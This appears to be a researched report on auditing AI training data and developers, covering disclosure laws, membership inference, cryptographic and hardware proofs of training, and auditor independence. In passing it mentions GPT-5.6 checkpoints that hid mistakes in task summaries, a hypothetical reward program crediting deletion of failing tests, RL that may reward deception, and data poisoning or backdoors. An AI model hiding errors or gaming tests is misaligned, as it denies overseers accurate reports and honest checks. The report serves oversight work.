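OpenAI would need to explain two of its answers in an audit. Its crawling period begins in 2013, more than two years before the company existed, perhaps because it includes pages that somebody else collected. OpenAI also answers "No" when asked whether it used people's interactions with the model for training, but then lists ChatGPT conversations under its other products. These statements may be consistent if OpenAI counts only conversations with Astra as interactions with "the model", though few ChatGPT users would make that distinction.

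The list of models that generated training data is the most useful line for safety. OpenAI names GPT-5.6 among the models that generated data for Astra, so an auditor could ask whether any of it came from the GPT-5.6 checkpoints that hid mistakes in their task summaries. If Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model, as OpenAI says, it is less likely to have acquired hidden traits, but it could still have learned bad behavior that is visible in the examples.

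An outsider cannot learn much more than this because OpenAI doesn't disclose checkpoints or amounts, and the name GPT-5.6 covers several models. The auditor would need the full lineage record to find out which of those models generated a particular example.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is even less specific. It covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and names no public dataset. It lists the "Gemini 3 family" as the source of synthetic data for the same family, so a reader can't tell which model generated data for which. The summary was due when Google put Gemini 3 Pro on the EU market, but it dates from July 2026, about seven months later.

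### How the summaries score

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out a way to grade these summaries. One evaluator answers up to 242 questions about a summary, scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and gives the more important questions more weight. A second evaluator checks the work. The weighted scores produce separate grades for transparency (how clear and complete the information is) and usefulness (whether readers can act on it).

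A review in January 2026 found no training-data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The best of the five documents it graded was for Apertus, an open Swiss model, and scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. This shows that a complete and readable summary is possible, though it is easier for a project that already publishes its data.

Developers published many more summaries once enforcement began. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list kept by the research group AI Accountability Lab, had 80 summaries by early December, with 46 models still missing one. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's summary 56% (C) for transparency and 49% (D+) for usefulness. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had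 named the specific sites it crawled. The lab also cites a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

The evaluators give credit for optional details, so a low grade does not by itself prove a breach of the law. Anthropic's section on public datasets scored 100% for "correctness", but the evaluators had no access to the data and could judge only what Anthropic had written, so a high grade does not prove that a summary is true.

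The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from researchers at Stanford and other universities, also measures what companies disclose, which can't show whether they follow their stated policies. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from changes to some of the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which sets out the evidence for that company, quotes Anthropic's statements that its crawler follows site owners' instructions and avoids password-protected pages. Checking whether the crawler does so would require its logs.

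### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains that it requires developers whose generative AI systems are publicly available to Californians to provide a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), including the sources of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

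Developers post these statements on their own websites. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies working to comply. Model Republic's blog post *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* points out that the title of Anthropic's PDF still contained the word "DRAFT". The post's larger claim, that an AI wrote the document, relies on a single detection program. Whether the statement is accurate matters more than whether an AI wrote it, but readers cannot check its accuracy.

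xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, before it took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and claimed that it violated constitutional protections for speech, property and due process. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March to suspend the law during the case, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win.

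The ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* that xAI appealed and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom". In the summer, CAIDP expected the appeal court to rule later in 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* describes its brief urging the court to reject xAI's free-speech argument. The institute wants governments to have wide latitude to require accurate information about commercial products.

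xAI has published a European training-data summary for Grok 4.5, which AI Accountability Lab grades C for both transparency and usefulness. This makes it harder to argue that any high-level summary would destroy the company's secrets. But California and the EU do not require exactly the same information, so xAI could accept one law and still object to part of the other.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

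The EU template covers synthetic data better than California's law because it asks for the names of models on the market that generated the data. It also classifies feedback from other models during RL as synthetic data and human feedback as "other sources". A developer that followed the template closely would therefore disclose that it used RL and name some of the models involved.

The template does not require developers to disclose the tasks, the scoring programs, the rewards or the model's own attempts. Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 coding tasks, and the scoring program for 2,000 of them gives full marks for deleting a failing test. The developer could comply with the template by mentioning synthetic coding tasks and human feedback, without revealing the fault. Answering California's question about synthetic data would not reveal it either.

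A court could order a developer to produce reinforcement learning records if they were relevant to a claim, but copyright plaintiffs mostly need evidence about their own works. So although the New York inspections have given outsiders deep access to documents and output logs, they have not shown whether training rewarded deception.

### The trade-secret argument

xAI told the court that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The argument is strongest for the selection and mixture of data. Two developers can start with the same web archive and end up with very different models, because one filters it better or repeats the best pages more often. A competitor with the full recipe could skip years of experiments. The Commission accepted much of this reasoning and left the exact mixture out of its template.

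The trade-secret argument is weaker for the names of common sources. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that they use Common Crawl, and revealing which version they used would give away little about their filters. Disclosure could also expose developers to lawsuits, as the Law Society of Ireland warns, and Bartz v. Anthropic showed how expensive a record of pirated files can be. That risk explains some of the silence about sources, but it doesn't make the sources trade secrets.

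The New York inspections also show that a company can let outsiders search its training data without publishing the data. An independent auditor could use much the same arrangement and publish only the conclusions, such as whether the manifest was complete or whether a known faulty model had written any of the training examples.

The arrangement is slow, expensive and prone to disputes, as the lost search results and the motion over costs show. It also relies on a judge who can force a company to cooperate. An auditor without a court's backing would need similar powers from a law or a contract.

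To audit RL, an auditor would need to run the scoring program on honest and dishonest attempts and compare the rewards, because reading the program may not reveal how it behaves. A laptop with a search tool would not be enough for this. The auditor would need computing power and a working copy of the training environment, and the Microsoft protocol was not designed to provide either.

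## Checking training data without being handed it

The experts in the New York copyright case could search training data because a judge ordered it. Auditors without a court order can look for traces of the data in the model's behaviour, which takes little help from the developer. They can also ask the developer to prove facts about the training run with cryptography or special chips, without publishing the data.

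### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Training makes a model better at predicting the texts it learns from. An auditor can therefore feed a document to the model, record the probability it gives to each token, and treat unusually high probabilities as a sign that the model was trained on the document.

A high probability doesn't by itself show that a text was in the training data, because some texts are easy to predict. Suppose a model gives the typical token of a software licence a probability of 60%, and the typical token of an odd short story 20%. The model may still have been trained on the story and not the licence, since most licences are alike. The auditor needs comparison texts of the same kind that the developer cannot have used, such as stories the same author wrote after the model's release.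 If the typical token of those stories gets only 12%, the higher figure for the earlier story suggests that it was in the training data.

Simple versions of the test did hardly better than guessing. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) tried two older scores, perplexity and Min-K%, on scientific papers. Min-K% uses only the least predictable tokens. Given one paper from the training data and one from outside it, perplexity identified the right one 53.4% of the time and Min-K% 54.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The method they proposed in November 2026 reached 75.5%.

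Most of that improvement came from combining several scores and pooling the evidence from eight passages of each paper, since a plain average of the combined evidence already reached 76.0%. The new method also learns how much weight to give each score from a small set of documents whose status the auditor already knows. The old scores don't need these labels, which Niu and colleagues suggest the developer might supply.

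### One document, a collection and a list of suspects

To test a single document, the auditor:

1. cuts it into passages and computes the combined score for each;
2. compares each passage with passages from unused documents, which gives a *p*-value, the share of unused passages that score at least as high;
3. merges the *p*-values of the document's *J* passages into one document score;
4. compares that score with the scores of a fresh set of unused documents.

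The third step uses the formula

*T* = (1/*J*) Σ cot(π*pⱼ*)

The cotangent is close to zero when *p* is near 0.5 and very large when *p* is tiny, so one revealing passage can dominate the score. Suppose a paper has eight passages, seven with a *p*-value of 0.5 and one with 0.001. The formula gives a score of about 40, which would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the passages were independent. A plain average would hide the revealing passage. On the scientific papers, the formula ranked papers about as well overall as averaging did, but it raised the share of used papers caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from 7.4% to 15.6%.

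The fourth step controls false alarms. If an auditor compares the suspect document with 99 unused documents and two of them score at least as high, the suspect's *p*-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 3%. An auditor who flags only documents with *p*-values at or below 1% will wrongly flag an unused document at most 1% of the time.

A 1% false-positive rate is still too high when the auditor tests many documents. Suppose a publisher checks 1,000 papers with a test that flags 15.6% of the papers a developer used and 1% of those it didn't. If the developer used 500 of them, the test flags about 78 correctly and five wrongly. If it used only ten, the test flags one or two correctly and about ten wrongly, so most of the accusations are false.

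For a list of suspect documents, Niu and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, whose cut-off depends on how many documents look suspicious. The auditor sorts the *m* documents by *p*-value, finds the largest rank *r* at which the *p*-value is no more than (*r*/*m*) × *q*, and flags the first *r* documents. With 100 documents and *q* set at 10%, the auditor can flag ten if the tenth-smallest *p*-value is 0.01 or less. About one in 100 unused documents would have a *p*-value that low by chance, so about one of the ten documents would be wrongly flagged.

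To test a whole collection, the auditor compares the spread of scores for its documents with the spread for unused documents. The auditor shuffles the two groups together many times and counts how often a random split gives a difference as large as the real one. This can show that a collection was used in training even when no single document stands out.

Three of the four case studies cover all three questions. The ranges in the table run across collections of 30 to 100 documents.

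| | Scientific papers | Synthetic web text | Medical questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | Pythia, 2.8 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
| Training stage | Pretraining | Fine-tuning, ten passes over 10,000 documents | Fine-tuning, two passes over 89,732 records |
| Used document outscores an unused one | 75.5% | 84.8% | 97.0% |
| Used documents caught at 1% false alarms | 15.6% | 15.2% | 53.5% |
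| Collections detected when half the documents were used | About 75% to 100% | 96.7% to 100% | 100% |
| Used documents identified in those collections | Under 10% | Under a third | About 75% |

A publisher could thus learn with some confidence that a developer had used its journals, but still be unable to name most of the papers. Detection also gets much worse when the developer has used only a small part of a collection. When a tenth of a collection of synthetic texts had been used, the test detected this between 9% and 26% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

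Niu and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning texts left stronger signals because the models saw them repeatedly. Repetition can explain only part of the difference, because the medical records gave the clearest results after two passes, while the synthetic texts gave weaker ones after ten.

The fourth case study tests whether individual books were used in training, using about 34 short passages from each of 165 books. It treats the 105 books published by 2021 as probably used and the 60 from 2023 as unused. A score that reflected only a book's age would also separate these two groups, which is the usual weakness of choosing comparison texts by date.

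The false-alarm guarantees hold only if the comparison texts resemble the unused texts under test. With the medical records, when a tenth of the collection had been in training, filling the comparison set with long answers pushed false accusations above the guaranteed limit of 10%. An auditor also needs the model's token probabilities, which a chat window does not show. To check fine-tuning data, the auditor also needs access to the original model for comparison.

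### Fingerprints left by fine-tuning data

A developer that wants to hide its use of a dataset can paraphrase every record before training. Huang, Wu and colleagues showed in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (August 2026) that this can badly mislead a standard membership test. They imagined a company that secretly fine-tunes a model on an online clinic's conversations and claims to have used only conversations written by ChatGPT. When the clinic's conversations were paraphrased before training, the test pointed to the ChatGPT conversations as the training data, probably because synthetic text is simpler and easier to predict.

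Their alternative looks for the subject matter and word choice of a whole dataset, using only the model's ordinary answers. The auditor starts with blank prompts, uses slightly altered versions of the model's answers as new prompts, and repeats. Prompts taken from the clinic's own records would be a bad choice, because they could lead a model that was never trained on those records to imitate the clinic's style.

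The auditor then computes the similarity between the collected answers and the clinic's data:

similarity = *m* / e^(*k*γ)

*m* measures how closely the two sets agree in meaning, γ measures how much their vocabularies differ, and *k* sets the weight given to γ. Two sets of medical conversations may agree closely in meaning, so the vocabulary penalty helps distinguish the clinic's records from someone else's. The auditor reports use of the records only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the similarity is above a threshold.

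Huang and colleagues compared datasets directly and found a similarity of 0.966 between the clinic's conversations and their paraphrases, and 0.587 between the clinic's conversations and ChatGPT's. Their threshold was 0.6, so ChatGPT's conversations, which were not copied from the clinic's, fell only 0.013 below it. They report that the full audit also works despite paraphrasing and distillation, on models of up to 8 billion weights. But some of the words that remained after attempts at evasion, such as "ChatDoctor", are specific to this dataset, and ordinary prose may leave less evidence to detect.

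The method also cannot show which records a developer used. Two non-overlapping samples of 7,000 clinic conversations had a similarity of 0.990, so the method could not distinguish a developer that had lawfully licensed one sample from one that had stolen the other. The collected answers may also reproduce private training records, so the audit itself can leak personal data.

### Hash commitments and Merkle trees

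Inferring a model's training data after the fact can never be certain. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that developers should instead commit to their data before training. The basic tool is a hash commitment. The developer computes a hash of the data and gives it to someone outside the company. The developer can keep the data secret but cannot later substitute different data, because the hash would not match.

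A Merkle tree lets a developer prove that a file is in a dataset without revealing the other files. With a single hash of the whole dataset, the developer would have to reveal all of them. For a dataset of eight files, the developer hashes each file, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats this to get two hashes and then one, called the root, and publishes only the root. To prove that file 3 is in the dataset, it shows the auditor file 3 and three hashes: that of file 4, the one covering files 1 and 2, and the one covering files 5 to 8. The auditor recomputes the root and compares it with the published one.

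Each doubling of the dataset adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for OLMo 3's 3.87 billion pretraining documents would need 32 hashes. Akgül and colleagues include each example's source, licence and processing history in its hash, so the developer cannot change those descriptions later either.

Developers should add a secret random number to each file before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could guess a short text, hash it and see whether the result appears in the tree.

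### What a random check catches

Once the root is fixed, an auditor can pick files at random and ask the developer to open them under supervision. Large developers split their data into many files, called shards. If 1% of the shards are misdeclared, for example with pirated books labelled as licensed, the chance of finding at least one among 300 is the same as for faulty documents:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

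If instead one document in a million is bad, inspecting 300 documents has about a 0.03% chance of finding at least one bad document. The table also shows this chance for larger samples.

| Share of bad items | 300 inspected | 3,000 inspected | 30,000 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
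| 1 in a million | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

Random checks therefore catch large-scale misreporting but miss small poisoning attacks, which can work with 250 documents. The figures also hold only if the inspector recognises a bad item on sight. A poisoned page that the developer collected in good faith will match its hash and description.

The order of events matters as much as the sample size. If the developer learns, before committing to the root, which shards the auditor will open, it can clean up only those shards.

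### Proof-of-training-data

A root shows what data the developer had, but not whether the developer trained on that data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces a way to check this. The developer gives a trusted verifier the data, the training code and the checkpoints, and the verifier tests whether they are consistent with each other.

1. Before training, the developer hashes every data point, then hashes all those hashes together with a random number. The result is the seed.
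2. The seed determines both the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data would give a completely different order.
3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints along the way.
4. The verifier recomputes the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the order follow from it.
5. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that supposedly came just before it.
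6. If a stretch of training looks suspicious, the verifier repeats it and compares the resulting weights.

The fifth step works because a model temporarily overfits to whatever it has just seen. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the verifier computes

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on *d*

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Suppose held-out documents have an average loss of 3.30 throughout, while documents from the seventh segment of the data have a loss of 3.32 at checkpoint 6 and 3.18 at checkpoint 7. Their memorisation score, which is the held-out loss minus their own, rises from −0.02 to 0.12 just when the developer claims to have trained on them. If the developer had invented checkpoint 7, the score would not rise like this.

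Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion. The memorisation tests need only 1% of the training data, and together with the seed check they use about 1.3% of the original training compute. Repeating suspicious stretches of training takes more compute, and the verifier needs hardware that can repeat them.

The tests detected a developer that joined two different training runs together, and one that skipped as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used in a segment. Undeclared additions are harder to find, because the verifier cannot check whether a model has memorised texts the verifier has not been shown. Repeating the training for a segment did reveal that computer code making up 5% of the data had been added to ordinary web text. But the verifier has to choose a segment that contains the addition, so a modest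 addition to a few segments could go undetected.

The paper acknowledges that the method cannot yet detect backdoors. The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the seed depends on the full dataset and a model in RL generates its data during training. It therefore cannot be used to check the stage at which a scoring program may reward deception.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The developer commits to the secret, such as a model's weights, and translates the computation into equations. Checking every equation would mean redoing the work, so the proof system combines them into polynomials and tests these at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. With around 10⁷⁶ points to choose from, a false claim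 has almost no chance of passing.

Proving every step of a training run this way is extremely slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several earlier systems. Kaizen, the one with the largest model, took 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image model with 10.1 million weights. The GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues used had 18,000 steps. Even if each step took no longer to prove for that model, which is 12 times as large, proving the whole run would take about six months.

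Fine-tuning is easier to prove when the developer trains only a small add-on with LoRA. Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, so 1,000 steps would take at most about nine hours. They combine the proofs of all the steps into one file of 4 to 6 megabytes, which an auditor can check in under a fifth of a second. Their proof covers the choice of examples as well as the arithmetic, so it can also enforce rules such as a limit on how many examples come from one source. These figures deserve some caution until another team reproduces them, especially because the preprint also discusses unrelated work on Wi-Fi sensing at length.

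The newest work handles much larger models by proving something easier. In a method Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. The developer cannot tune the model to the passages because it committed before seeing them. For a model with 13 billion weights and a passage of 512 tokens, a proof would take about 131 seconds, after roughly half an hour to commit to the weights. Both times are estimates, calculated by adding up measurements of the separate operations on artificial data.

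This proves nothing about which data trained the model, and the authors warn against treating it as a guarantee of provenance. But it could allow membership inference without direct access to the model. The auditor would send suspect and comparison passages, and the developer would return a proven loss for each. At 131 seconds per passage, a thousand passages would take about a day and a half.

Another approach relies on an authority to vouch for the data. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a proof that an answer came from a model fine-tuned on a dataset the authority signed. The auditor has to trust the authority's judgement of the dataset.

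### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation replaces most of the mathematics with trust in a chip. The developer runs its training program in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the rest of the system cannot read or alter. The chip hashes the program at startup and signs the hash with a key the developer cannot extract. An auditor who knows the hash of the approved program can then confirm that this program ran.

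Developers train large models on graphics chips, so the attestation has to cover those chips as well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on recent hardware. The main processor and the graphics chips each produce a signed report, and the links between them carry only encrypted data. The graphics chips release their encryption keys only after the reports pass the check.

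*PAL\*M*, by Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (January 2026), adds hashes of the data, the settings and the finished model to the signed report, tying a particular model to a particular dataset. The largest model they trained from scratch was GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and the largest they fine-tuned had 8 billion. They report an overhead of under 11% for common operations.

A training set is often too big for protected memory, so the program reads it from an ordinary disk, where someone could alter a record between the check and its use. The system therefore hashes each record as the program reads it, and multiplies the hashes so that the order of reading doesn't matter. Calculating simple statistics for a large collection of books took 9.6 hours with the hashing and 5.5 without it. When the collection fitted in protected memory, the extra time was negligible. Chantasantitam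 and colleagues expect hashing to take up a small share of training time, because the model's own calculations take up most of it.

Confidential mode already adds little overhead when running finished models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. But older graphics chips have no protected mode, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) considers it impractical to train a large model entirely within a protected main processor. It proposes that the unprotected chips do the heavy computation and the protected processor recompute a random part of it.

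Attestation also depends on who has physical access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that customers have to trust the cloud company to guard the hardware against physical attacks. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave such attacks out of their security analysis. If a developer trains in its own data centre, the company under audit also guards the chips, so an auditor would want seals, cameras or a separate operator before relying on the signatures.

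### Safety cases that outsiders can check

A 2026 proposal would use the same tools to make safety cases checkable. It starts from the problem that a model's public name does not identify a fixed set of weights, so outsiders can't tell whether the model they use is the one the developer tested. The proposal has three steps:

1. The developer publishes a hash of each released model as part of its name, and runs the model in a way that gives the same output every time.
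2. It carries out the tests for the system card inside a trusted execution environment, which records complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation.
3. It deposits an exact copy of the model with a third party, to be opened on an agreed schedule, for example once public models have overtaken it on every risk that the developer tracks.

Until the copy becomes public, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular answers. Anyone could later rerun the tests on the released copy and compare the transcripts.

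The second step would show which checkpoint produced a published refusal rate. It would not show whether the developer had run the test ten times and published the best result, since each run would have a valid attestation. The developer could rule this out by registering every test before starting it. If it also put the Merkle root of the training data in the record, auditors could connect a safety figure to the data used to train the model.

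### Proving that nothing else went in

A proof can show that a developer used the data it declared, but showing that it used nothing else takes further assumptions. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that trains first on privately scraped data and then on the approved dataset. A proof of the second stage would be correct but would omit the scraped data.

The auditor has to know where training began to close this gap. Choi and colleagues derive the starting weights from the seed, so the developer cannot begin with a model it has already trained. The fine-tuning proof starts from a public model instead and does not cover that model's earlier training.

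The auditor also has to know that the proof covers every later step and ends with the model that customers use. Attestation can establish much of this if the approved program starts from random weights and accepts no data except the declared files. But the developer could run that program for the auditor and release a different model, so the hash in the report has to match the hash of the released model. Records of computing time also help. If the chips ran for 60 days and the declared run accounts for 45, the developer should explain the other 15.

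Even a complete proof does not show where the data came from. If an older model wrote some of the declared examples, the new model may have picked up its faults, and the proof will still be valid. Finding the source requires the lineage record.

Membership inference can also help detect undeclared training data. If a developer declares its whole dataset and a strong test indicates that the model was trained on a collection outside it, the declaration is in doubt. The auditor has to suspect that collection already to know to test for it, and has to rule out that the declared data contained copies of it.

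### What the developer has to concede

| Method | What the developer concedes | Largest model shown | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Token probabilities, and perhaps labelled examples | 6.9 billion weights | Running the model on the texts | Light use; texts the auditor does not have |
| Dataset fingerprints | Ordinary use of the model | 8 billion | Many queries | Which records the developer used |
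| Merkle root with random checks | A hash, and a supervised look at some files | Does not depend on the model | Hashing and inspectors' time | Small poisoning; files left out of the tree |
| Proof-of-training-data | Data, code and checkpoints, to a trusted verifier | 1 billion | 1.3% of training compute, plus repeated segments | Small additions, backdoors, RL |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Commitments and proofs | 10.1 million, for full training | 882 seconds per step | Anything in the starting model |
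| Zero-knowledge proof of a test result | Commitments and proofs | 13 billion | About 131 seconds per passage, estimated | The training data |
| Hardware attestation | A program open to inspection, on approved chips | 124 million trained, 8 billion fine-tuned | Under 11% for common operations | Physical tampering |

Behavioural tests suit a rightsholder facing a developer that refuses to cooperate, because they need the fewest concessions from it. They give only probabilities, and only about texts or datasets the rightsholder already has. The proofs give firmer answers, but a developer will produce them only if it is willing or legally required to. Proof-of-training-data does not keep the developer's secrets from the verifier, who sees nearly everything. Choi and colleagues suggest running it on an isolated computer that both sides trust, which would be similar to the secure room in New York.

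No proof of training has been demonstrated on a model close in size to the leading ones. Even OLMo 3, with 32 billion weights, is more than 250 times the size of the largest model that Chantasantitam and colleagues trained from scratch under attestation. A Merkle root is practical at any scale today, and an auditor with access to the files can use it. But the developer has to compute it and deposit it with an outsider during training, because a root made after a dispute begins proves only what files the developer had by then.

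## Who appoints and pays the auditor

Even with good access and complete records, an audit is of little use to the public if the auditor softens its report to please the company. The best evidence on how serious this problem can be, and how to prevent it, comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement there in a two-year field experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

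### The Gujarat trial

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the government's limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant. Duflo and colleagues found that the true share was 59%, so at least 52% of plants had received a false pass. Auditors systematically reported readings just below the limit. Careless measurement would have produced errors in both directions, so this pattern suggests that auditors chose the numbers to suit their clients.

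Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Auditors then reported much more truthfully, and far fewer plants received a false pass. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a Harvard Business School summary for managers, puts the drop in false reports at 80%. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

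The trial simultaneously changed how auditors were appointed, paid and checked, so it does not show how much each change contributed. Paying auditors from a central fund might achieve little if companies could still choose their own auditors.

Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety. A second inspector can measure the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that one set of test runs can give very different scores under different rules, so if a second inspector reached a different figure, it would not necessarily mean anyone had lied. Random assignment would also be harder, because only a few companies build the leading models and few organisations can assess them.

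The Gujarat trial shows that auditors can report differently about the same kind of plant when the plant stops choosing and paying them, which is a good reason to look closely at who chooses and pays AI auditors. But it is weak evidence of how often AI evaluators skew their findings. Most specialised evaluators are non-profits whose standing depends on other researchers' trust, and Gujarat's auditors may have had less to lose.

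### Accenture and the open letter

The consulting company Accenture was the first evaluator that Anthropic named after Dario Amodei's September pledge. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the company helps businesses and governments use AI in many industries, so it knows how customers use models in practice. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

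Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic justified this by the "importance and urgency" of the work and said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic is right that no settled system for funding evaluators exists, and waiting for one would have delayed the work.

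The larger problem is Accenture's other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group built around Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use Claude, and the companies would jointly develop products for banks, healthcare providers and public agencies. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in its clients adopting Claude. If Faculty, which Accenture owns, reported that Claude often deceived its users, Accenture could lose sales worth more than the evaluation fee.

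Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days earlier. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers. Having several clients makes Accenture less dependent on any one, but it still earns money from selling the kind of AI systems it evaluates.

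On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times gives their minimum conditions:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them.
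- It should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture's joint business group is hard to reconcile with the condition on commercial business. But the conditions do not forbid a developer from paying for an evaluation, so a firm with no other ties to Anthropic could charge the company a fixed fee and still meet them.

They are also close to Anthropic's own. According to Clubic, the company said in October that evaluators should not hold shares in it or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator with something substantial to lose can have a conflict of interest without being dependent. This matters because Anthropic could argue that a company as large as Accenture does not depend on it.

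### Stakes other than fees

METR's funding avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. It does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and it took none from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack. It has reported about $71 million in funding commitments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists METR's donors as individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

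AI companies give METR access to models and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If a company withdrew this support, METR would lose tools for its other work too. Publishing the value of the tokens each company provides would help readers judge how much this matters.

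Access is probably a stronger source of pressure. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who need a developer's cooperation to test its next model may avoid findings that could jeopardise that cooperation. In its list of assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, METR labels 12 as partnerships and three as having no company involvement, which suggests how much it relies on cooperation. All three concerned models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download many of their models. An evaluator that fell out with the developer of a closed model such as Claude would have no comparable way to test it.

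A developer can also influence who does the work. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI often approves the individual members of its assessors' teams. A security check is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but it gives researchers who hope to pass an incentive not to criticise OpenAI in public. To remove that incentive, OpenAI would need to publish its grounds for rejecting people.

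An auditor's owners can have a financial interest in staying on good terms with a developer that might buy the auditor, even if neither company owns shares in the other. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's owners now know roughly what OpenAI might pay and may hope for another offer. Rules that cover only fees and existing shareholdings would not address the prospect of a future purchase.

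An evaluator who wants a job at a developer may soften a report even if the developer gives them nothing in return. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction, along with mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. The disclosures should include shares in rival developers, because a former OpenAI engineer who still owns OpenAI stock could profit from finding fault with Anthropic. That conflict would damage an audit as much as the more usual bias in the developer's favor.

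David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That answers part of the criticism, but it does not rule out donations from people who own part of Anthropic without being executives there.

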